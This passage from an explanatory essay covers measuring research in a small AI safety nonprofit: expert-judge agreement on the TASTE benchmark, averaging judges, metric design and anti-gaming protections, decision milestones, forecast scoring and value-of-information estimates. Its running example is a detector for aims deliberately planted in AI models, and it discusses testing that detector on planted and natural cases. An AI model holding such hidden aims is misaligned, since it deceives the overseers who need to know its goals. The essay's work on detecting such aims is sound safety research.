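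Low agreement between judges can also make two things look equal when they aren't. In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare the model's proposals with reworded human ones, and each side won about half the time. But the researchers agreed with each other only about half the time, so either the proposals were equally good or the researchers couldn't tell which were better. A separate blind trial included two AI-written proposals in a real selection meeting. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

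### What the 77 per cent means

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements, made after discussion, in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that human experts match the labels 77 per cent of the time. That estimate often combines scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. The overall estimate falls to about 70 per cent without the four proposals that appeared most often.

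The 77 per cent figure therefore reflects agreement about the easier cases. A director who asks a colleague to choose between two decent proposals should expect agreement closer to the 53 per cent figure.

The best of the 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time, and the worst matched them 41 per cent of the time. If all 19 had guessed on the 92 pairs, the best score would also have been about 60 per cent on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it was allowed to reason for longer, and rose by the same amount in a harder version of the test. It did worst on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, apparently because it gave too much weight to how closely each proposal answered that question.

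Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, even though they came out after Fable 5 and were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

A model can also fail the test by disagreeing with experts who are wrong. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. This matches the schedule Baig and colleagues describe, which allowed 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them.

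*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids the problem by scoring judgement against experimental results. An AI model designs a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each of eight tasks as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard's score with less than half the computing, with a confidence interval for its advantage of 1.15 to 4.37 times.

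A model can beat experts at choosing experiments, while other models barely predict which proposals experts prefer. The tests behind these results differ in many ways, and a model that sees results as it goes has an easier task than one that must judge a written plan. Still, the contrast is a reason to check expert judgement against outcomes wherever outcomes exist. *TastyBench* tries to do this with little effort by using how quickly a paper gathers citations instead of expert opinion, but early citations undervalue novel work.

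### A fixed panel as a measure

Some researchers want to turn expert opinion into a number that the field can track. One proposal is to ask 15 recognised AI safety experts how likely a given alignment method is to make very capable AI benefit humanity, assuming that nobody uses the AI maliciously. The method would pass if their average estimate exceeded a threshold such as 75 per cent.

An average can hide the opinions that matter most. If 12 experts say 95 per cent and three say 10 per cent, the average is 78 per cent and the method passes. For a technology that could cause a catastrophe, the first step is to find out what the three are worried about.

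The experts also have to answer the same question. When someone tried to average 24 researchers' published estimates of the risk from AI, one of them objected that his 30 per cent referred to a very specific way of building an AI system. He thought the figure for that case should perhaps be 50 per cent, and that his answer to the broader question might be 10 per cent. Asking the panel directly would solve this problem if the question defined the method and its use precisely.

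A panel's judgement may depend on who sits on it. The people who understand a research agenda best are often those who work on it, while outsiders may miss how its parts fit together, as happened in the 2016 review of MIRI. The ten researchers in TASTE all came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and Baig and colleagues warn that these researchers' views may not represent the field. Panel members may also hope for a grant from the funder who asks for their opinion, which gives them a reason to praise the funder's favourite approach. In a small field, most qualified people are in this position. Confidential ratings help only if the funder can't guess who gave them.

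A yearly rating can also change for reasons unrelated to research. If the panel comes to expect dangerous AI sooner, it may lower its estimate for a method that has improved. To detect this, the organiser could ask the panel to rate an unchanged proposal from an earlier year alongside the new ones. Any such scale will probably need this precaution, since raters at 80,000 Hours disagreed even with their own earlier ratings.

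The cost of expert judgement depends almost entirely on how carefully the experts read. A researcher costs the imaginary nonprofit roughly $150 an hour. At that rate, 15 experts who spend ten minutes each cost $375 per proposal. If each spent 100 hours, as Daniel Dewey did on MIRI's agenda, one assessment would cost $225,000. A small group can afford to have two or three people read carefully, or many people read quickly.

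### When averaging helps

Whether more judges are better depends on why each of them is wrong. Suppose one judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with the true value of projects. If *r* is the correlation between any two judges' ratings, the average of *k* judges has a correlation with true value of

0.3 × √(*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*))

Suppose each judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with the truth. If the judges' errors are independent, the correlation between two judges' ratings, *r*, comes only from what each gets right, and it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If shared assumptions lead them to make similar errors, *r* might be 0.5.

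| Number of judges | Independent errors (*r* = 0.09) | Shared errors (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Suppose a director must pick one of 20 projects. If five judges rate the projects and their errors are independent, the top-rated project has an expected true value 1.07 standard deviations above the average. The figure is 0.93 for a proxy that has a correlation of 0.5 with true value, and 0.72 for five judges whose errors are shared. Judges with shared errors agree with each other far more, so a director who chose between the two panels by inter-rater reliability would choose the worse one.

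The disagreements in TASTE suggest which errors averaging can remove. Baig and colleagues had a model classify 129 of them. In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one did not know about earlier work. These mistakes are mostly independent, so more judges would help, and so would discussion between them. Averaging two researchers' scores did not raise agreement in TASTE, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest gain. Another 23 per cent of the disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems will behave. Averaging helps with these only if the errors fall on both sides of the truth. In 21 per cent, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. There may be no error to average out in these cases, and the organisation should decide for itself what it cares about most.

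Shared beliefs that were never discussed are the most dangerous, because nobody disagreed about them. If all five researchers at the imaginary nonprofit assume that planted aims resemble natural ones, averaging their ratings does not reduce any error this assumption causes. Adding 15 colleagues who think the same way would raise the correlation only from 0.39 to 0.41. Adding just one outsider, no better at judging but with errors independent of theirs, would raise it to 0.46 if the director gave the outsider's rating as much weight as the five researchers' ratings combined.

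## Methods for choosing a proxy and keeping it useful

Metrics and expert ratings fail in different ways, so most directors will want both. They still have to decide which metrics and ratings to use, how much staff time to spend on them and what to do with the results.

### Designing a metric in six steps

Manheim set out a process for designing metrics in 2023. A team first works out the metric's purpose, who will use it and what causes what in the system it measures. The team then states its goal, decides which qualities the metric needs, lists candidate metrics, plans how to use them and sets a date for revising them.

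A team that disagrees about its goal can't choose a sensible metric. Suppose two of the five interpretability researchers want a detector that developers will use, and the other three want to understand how models represent their aims. A compromise such as counting papers about detectors would serve neither group. Manheim recommends a structured discussion, and warns that a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than none. Such discussions take a lot of staff time in a large organisation, but five people can probably have one in an afternoon.

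An ideal metric is simple, fair, trusted and hard to corrupt, produces results quickly, and uses data that is available and cheap to collect. No metric has all seven qualities. For example, a test that outsiders run is hard to corrupt but slow and expensive.

The team should choose candidate proxies for their relevance, not because the data already exist. Manheim's cautionary example is the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The physicist who proposed it recommended it partly because it was easy to compute from a citation database. Universities now use it for hiring and promotion, although it undervalues datasets and software, which people cite less than their importance deserves. It would also undervalue the work of a safety group whose main product is a tool.

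For each candidate proxy, the team asks what it leaves out. They can sometimes find out by testing the proxy on a case where they already know the truth. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with sparse autoencoders, using artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. A team that tracked only explained variance would have thought its tool worked well.

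Next, the team imagines how the metric will fail, an exercise often called a pre-mortem. Each interpretability researcher could imagine that, a year from now, the planted-aims score has reached 95 per cent but the detector is useless, and write down why. One might suggest that the planted aims had become easier to detect. Another might notice that a detector that flags every model would score 100 per cent, so the test also needs models with nothing to find. Manheim warns against closing every loophole with a rule about methods. A school that counts teachers' classroom hours discourages lesson planning, but if it prescribes planning hours too, teachers can no longer act on their own judgement of what their pupils need.

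The last step is to set a date for reviewing the metric and to name events that would trigger an earlier review. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs* suggests borrowing such a trigger from machine learning. Engineers test a model on examples left out of its training, and stop training when its performance on those examples gets worse, even if its training score is still rising. The nonprofit could keep some planted aims out of the detector's development. If the detector improves on the familiar cases but not on these, further work on the score is probably wasted.

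Manheim supports the process with examples from education, medicine and driverless cars, but doesn't test whether teams that follow it choose better metrics. He adds that a team should spend time on design in proportion to the metric's importance. For a group of five, a day in the first year and a couple of hours each year after that seems enough.

### Protections that suit a group of five

Manheim describes four main ways to make a metric harder to game: diversification, secrecy, randomisation and specification after the fact. He had large systems in mind, where the people who set a metric may never meet the people it measures. In an office of five, everybody knows what the director is counting and who did the work.

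*Diversification* means using several measures, so that neglecting one part of the goal shows up in at least one of them. Organisations of any size can do this, and the experiments on surrogation also support it. But a team has to work out how people could game each added measure, and extra measures add little if the same trick works on all of them. For example, testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat in every test. The nonprofit would make this mistake if it used three scores that all relied on its own way of planting aims.

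*Secrecy* stops people from aiming at a measure. It works only if they understand the goal, and it becomes less effective as they work out what is being measured. Five colleagues can't keep a metric secret from each other for long, and trying would damage the trust a small group relies on. They can keep the questions secret instead, as an examiner does. For example, another organisation can plant the aims that the team has to find and reveal them only after the test, so that everyone knows the metric but not the answers.

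*Randomisation* makes gaming less rewarding because people can't predict what will count. Choosing the weights of a bonus by lottery would seem absurd in a small nonprofit, and Manheim concedes that people may find it unfair. Random checks are more acceptable. Suppose the group produces 40 experimental results a year and reruns four at random. If three of the 40 are wrong, the reruns have only a 28 per cent chance of including at least one of those three. The checks would find few errors, but they give everyone a reason to keep code and notes that a colleague can follow.

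*Specification after the fact* means choosing the measure, or its weights, once the work is done. People can't aim at a measure that hasn't been chosen yet, and the evaluator can ignore results that seem to have been gamed. But the evaluator can also choose measures that justify a decision already made. Manheim suggests limiting the evaluator to dropping or reweighting measures from a list published beforehand, and having an uninvolved person decide. A director who manages five people is too involved to do this, but an outside adviser could do it once a year.

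A simpler protection is to set a minimum standard and give no credit for exceeding it. The nonprofit could require its detector to raise false alarms on fewer than 5 per cent of clean models, then stop working on that number. Limits can backfire, though. Manheim repeats a warning that when regulators capped the duty hours of airline crews, airlines tried to get as close to the cap as possible.

### How far along the chain to measure

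Funders often want a nonprofit to measure as far along the chain from outputs to impact as it can. Ebrahim and Rangan (2014) argue in *What Impact?* that this makes sense only in two uncommon situations.

Ebrahim and Rangan describe two kinds of organisation that can reasonably claim outcomes. The first kind does one narrow thing, and good evidence links its outputs to outcomes. Aravind Eye Hospital in southern India performed more than 340,000 operations in 2012, mostly for cataracts, with less than half the complication rate of British hospitals. It can measure whether its patients see better, but it does not try to measure whether they escape poverty. The second kind controls many of the steps that lead to the outcome. The Harlem Children's Zone in New York runs programmes from prenatal classes to college preparation within about 100 city blocks, so it can track how many of its students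 get into college. When other organisations claim outcomes, Ebrahim and Rangan think they waste resources at best and deceive people at worst.

Ebrahim (2019), in *Measuring Social Change*, developed this into a rule based on how well the organisation understands what causes the outcome and how much control it has.

| | Little control over outcomes | More control over outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Causes well understood** | Measure outputs (an ambulance service) | Measure outputs and outcomes for individuals, sometimes for society (job training combined with placement and coaching) |
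| **Causes poorly understood** | Measure influence on others (a campaign for the rights of informal workers) | Measure outcomes for individuals and society (a coalition to end homelessness in a city) |

An ambulance service should measure how fast it arrives and how good its care is on the way to hospital, because the patient's later health also depends on the hospital, follow-up care and diet, as Ebrahim explains in Tufts Now's *Making Social Change Efforts More Effective* (2019). One campaign for informal workers can't show that it improved working conditions, but can plausibly claim to have influenced the International Labour Organization's standards.

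The interpretability nonprofit is in the same category as the campaign, because it doesn't control what developers do and doesn't know whether a better score on planted aims leads to better detection of natural ones. By Ebrahim's rule, it should measure influence, such as a developer changing its pre-release tests because of the detector. In an earlier article in Alliance magazine, he suggested measuring no further than outputs in these circumstances. The later advice suits research better, because a list of papers shows little about whether anyone needed them. But an organisation can easily exaggerate its influence, so it should also ask the developer what would have happened without the detector.

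Measuring only outputs works best when other people's research has already linked them to outcomes. Acumen, a fund that invests in businesses serving poor people, counts the mosquito nets its companies make and relies on published studies to link nets to less malaria. No published study shows how many natural aims the nonprofit's detector will catch for each planted one. Unlike most charities, though, the nonprofit can investigate that relationship itself, because it exists to answer such questions.

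Ebrahim developed the rule from case studies chosen to illustrate it. Its main danger is that a nonprofit usually judges for itself how well it understands the causes, so it can claim ignorance to avoid harder measurement. He proposes that funders measure the wider results, because they support many organisations and can see how the work fits together. This is reasonable for homelessness, where a city can count the people without homes, but AI safety funders have no equivalent count.

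### Milestones that can end a project

An ordinary milestone records whether a team did what it planned, while a *decision milestone* consists of a question, a date and the result that would end the project. Researchers who have spent a year on a method can nearly always find a reason to continue, but this is harder if they wrote down beforehand what would change their minds.

The closest published example from AI safety is the test that helped persuade Google DeepMind's team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, a much simpler method that needs far less compute, so the result was easy to act on. If the team had only measured whether sparse autoencoders beat chance, it might have carried on as before.

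The interpretability nonprofit wants to know whether the detector finds aims that nobody planted. Suppose it will end the project on 30 September if the detector has found three or fewer of ten natural cases. If the detector's true detection rate is 60 per cent, this rule has a 5 per cent chance of ending the project by mistake. If the true rate is only 20 per cent, the project has a 12 per cent chance of continuing. If the test covers only five cases and the project ends when the detector finds one or none, these chances rise to 9 and 26 per cent. The nonprofit can calculate them before the test to see whether the result will be clear enough to justify the decision.

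The plan also needs a rule for what to do if the test isn't finished, since natural cases are hard to find. The group could agree that if it has found fewer than five by September, it will pause work on the detector and spend one more month looking. Without such a rule, a project could continue indefinitely without being tested.

Researchers should not lose their jobs because their project ends. In the lemonade experiment, the threat of being stopped early cancelled the benefit of a contract that encouraged exploration. A director who wants an honest test of a project should promise the researchers other work before the test starts.

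Decision milestones suit a method that already exists better than an idea that is still forming. A comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to theories of change because nobody can specify the most important breakthroughs in advance, which is much the same objection Ngo made to metrics. The post's time limit on exploration partly answers this, and the nonprofit could similarly give each researcher a day a week without milestones. That might still be too little for a breakthrough, but a group that renews its funding every two years can't offer much more.

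### Forecasting the group's own results

A milestone becomes more informative if the researchers first write down how likely they are to meet it. The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of these forecasts. For each forecast, the scorer takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the researchers met the milestone or 0 if they didn't, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything gets 0.25.

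Suppose the nonprofit made four forecasts in January.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least half of the aims planted by outsiders | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| The group tests ten natural cases by 30 September | 80% | No | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| At least three outside teams run the detector | 60% | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
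| A developer tries the detector before a release | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.93, so the Brier score is 0.93 ÷ 4 = 0.23, barely better than answering 50 per cent every time. Most of the score comes from the overconfident forecast about finding natural cases. If the group had put that forecast at 50 per cent, its score would have been 0.135.

Under this scoring rule, forecasters minimise their expected error on a given question by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely can expect an error of 0.21 if they write 70 per cent, and 0.25 if they write 90 per cent to impress the director. But people can still choose easy questions, and someone who predicted failure has a small reason to fail. A low score shows only that researchers can predict their results, not that they are making progress. The group should therefore use the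 scores to improve its planning, but not to reward anyone.

Grantmakers have the best records of such forecasts. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants and had marked 743 of them as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217. The stated probabilities were mostly about right, but of the eight predictions made with more than 90 per cent confidence, only slightly more than half came true. The staff were less good at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't, probably because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. They usually scored their own predictions, and 45 per cent of the predictions that had come due still had no true-or-false result.

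*Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, covers the 198 forecasts that GiveWell could already check, out of 660 made from 2021 to 2023. Staff found that they and their grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. Some forecasts were about GiveWell's own future analyses and came due before anyone had done them. In January 2022, for example, staff predicted what their cost-effectiveness estimate for a water programme would be by April 2023, but by then they had too little new data to update it. GiveWell considered lessons like this more valuable than the accuracy figures.

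A small group will learn more from individual surprises than from its average score. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 independent predictions a year, each with a 70 per cent chance of coming true, and correctly assigns each one 70 per cent. Through bad luck alone, this forecaster would score 0.25 or worse in 23 per cent of years.

### Choosing among six proxies

The interpretability nonprofit can now compare some candidates. The hours below are rough estimates of staff time per year.

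| Candidate | Link to the goal | Delay | Hours | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | Weak | Months | 5 | Very easy: split one result into two papers |
| Aims found, planted by the group itself | Weak to moderate | Days | 20 | Easy: plant obvious aims |
| Aims found, planted by outsiders | Moderate | A quarter | 80 | Hard while the outsiders keep the answers |
| Natural cases tested, and aims found in them | Strongest | Six months to a year | 120 | Hard if the group lists the cases in advance |
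| Outside teams that changed a decision because of the detector | Fairly strong | One to two years | 40 | Moderate: friends give polite answers |
| Outside reviews of the two best pieces of work | Moderate | Months | 20, plus $9,000 for reviewers | Moderate: choose friendly reviewers |

The paper count and the researchers' own planted-aims score take the least effort to collect, and the group should drop both from its reports. The paper count wouldn't help the group decide anything. Researchers will still compute their planted-aims score while they work, because they can use it to find out within a day whether a change to the code broke something, but nobody should judge the project by it.

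The test with outsiders' aims replaces that score. Another safety group could plant 20 simple aims and receive 20 in return, which makes the test practical. The result should inform decisions, not serve as a target. If the detector finds 15 of the 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 51 to 91 per cent, so a change of one or two aims between tests is very weak evidence that the detector has changed. A fall to five would be a reason to stop and investigate.

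The group's only target should be to test ten natural cases by 30 September, because the number tested measures whether the group is answering its main question. The number of aims found must not be a target, because the decision to continue the project depends on it and the researchers need to trust it.

Outside use is the measure closest to what Ebrahim means by influence, and it is mainly for the funder. Once a year, someone interviews about ten teams that downloaded the detector and asks what they did differently, what they would have done without it and whether they have any results to show. If the group set a target for this measure, it would have a reason to lead interviewees towards the answers it wanted.

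The $9,000 pays three reviewers $150 an hour to spend ten hours on each of two pieces of work. Their reviews inform decisions mainly by exposing errors and weak projects, since reviewers are poor at ranking good ones. If the group wants only three proxies, it should drop paid review first, or pay for reviews only before a large commitment.

The director should report the four results separately. A weighted total would hide differences between them, and the most useful finding might be that the detector does well on outsiders' aims and badly on natural ones.

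The four proxies take 260 hours a year. Making and scoring 20 forecasts adds about 7 hours, two meetings to discuss everything add 20, and the design day in the first year adds 40. The first-year total is 327 hours, or about 3 per cent of the 10,000 hours that five people work. At $150 an hour plus the reviewers' fees, this costs about $58,000, just under 4 per cent of the budget and somewhat below the share that 80,000 Hours spent on evaluation. More than a third of the hours go to the natural cases, which the group ought to test anyway as part of its research.

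### When measuring costs more than it returns

A measurement is worth collecting only if it could change what somebody does. Mary Kay Gugerty and Dean Karlan, who study evidence in the nonprofit sector, suggest in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that before collecting any data, an organisation ask whether it will take a specific action based on the findings, whether it has the resources to take that action, and whether it is committed to doing so. They warn that many organisations collect more data than they can analyse, and that this takes staff time away from other work.

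The test of natural cases takes 120 hours, or $18,000. Suppose the result will decide whether two researchers spend another year on the detector, at a cost of $600,000. The director thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the detector finds only 20 per cent of natural aims, and a 70 per cent chance that it finds 60 per cent. Assume that ending a hopeless project saves the full $600,000 for better work, and that ending a good one by mistake loses the same amount. With the error rates above, the expected benefit of the test is

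(0.30 × 0.88 − 0.70 × 0.055) × $600,000 ≈ $135,000

which is more than seven times its cost. The benefit shrinks in proportion to the amount at stake. Below about $80,000, or roughly three months of one researcher's time, the test costs more than it returns, and the director should just decide. If the group would continue whatever the result, the test is worth nothing to it at any price.

A measurement can also be worth paying for because it helps other people. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit that Karlan founded, has run more than 650 randomised trials since 2002. Most did not immediately change policy, but the organisation estimates that the few programmes others expanded produced benefits worth 74 times its total costs. Even if it deserved only a tenth of the credit, the return would be more than sevenfold. The estimate is rough, comes from an organisation that promotes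 trials, and can't show what would have happened without them. Still, most of the benefit came from people elsewhere who used the findings. The AI safety nonprofit's results on natural cases could help every group that tests detectors on planted aims, so it should publish them even if they lead it to end the project.

Few other measurements by a group of five would be useful to anyone else. Gugerty and Karlan advise small programmes not to force an answer about their impact, because with too little data they may pay a lot for an ambiguous result. For example, the nonprofit shouldn't pay a consultant to estimate how much it has reduced the risk of catastrophe. If a funder insists on a paper count, the group can compile it in an hour and leave it out of its own meetings.
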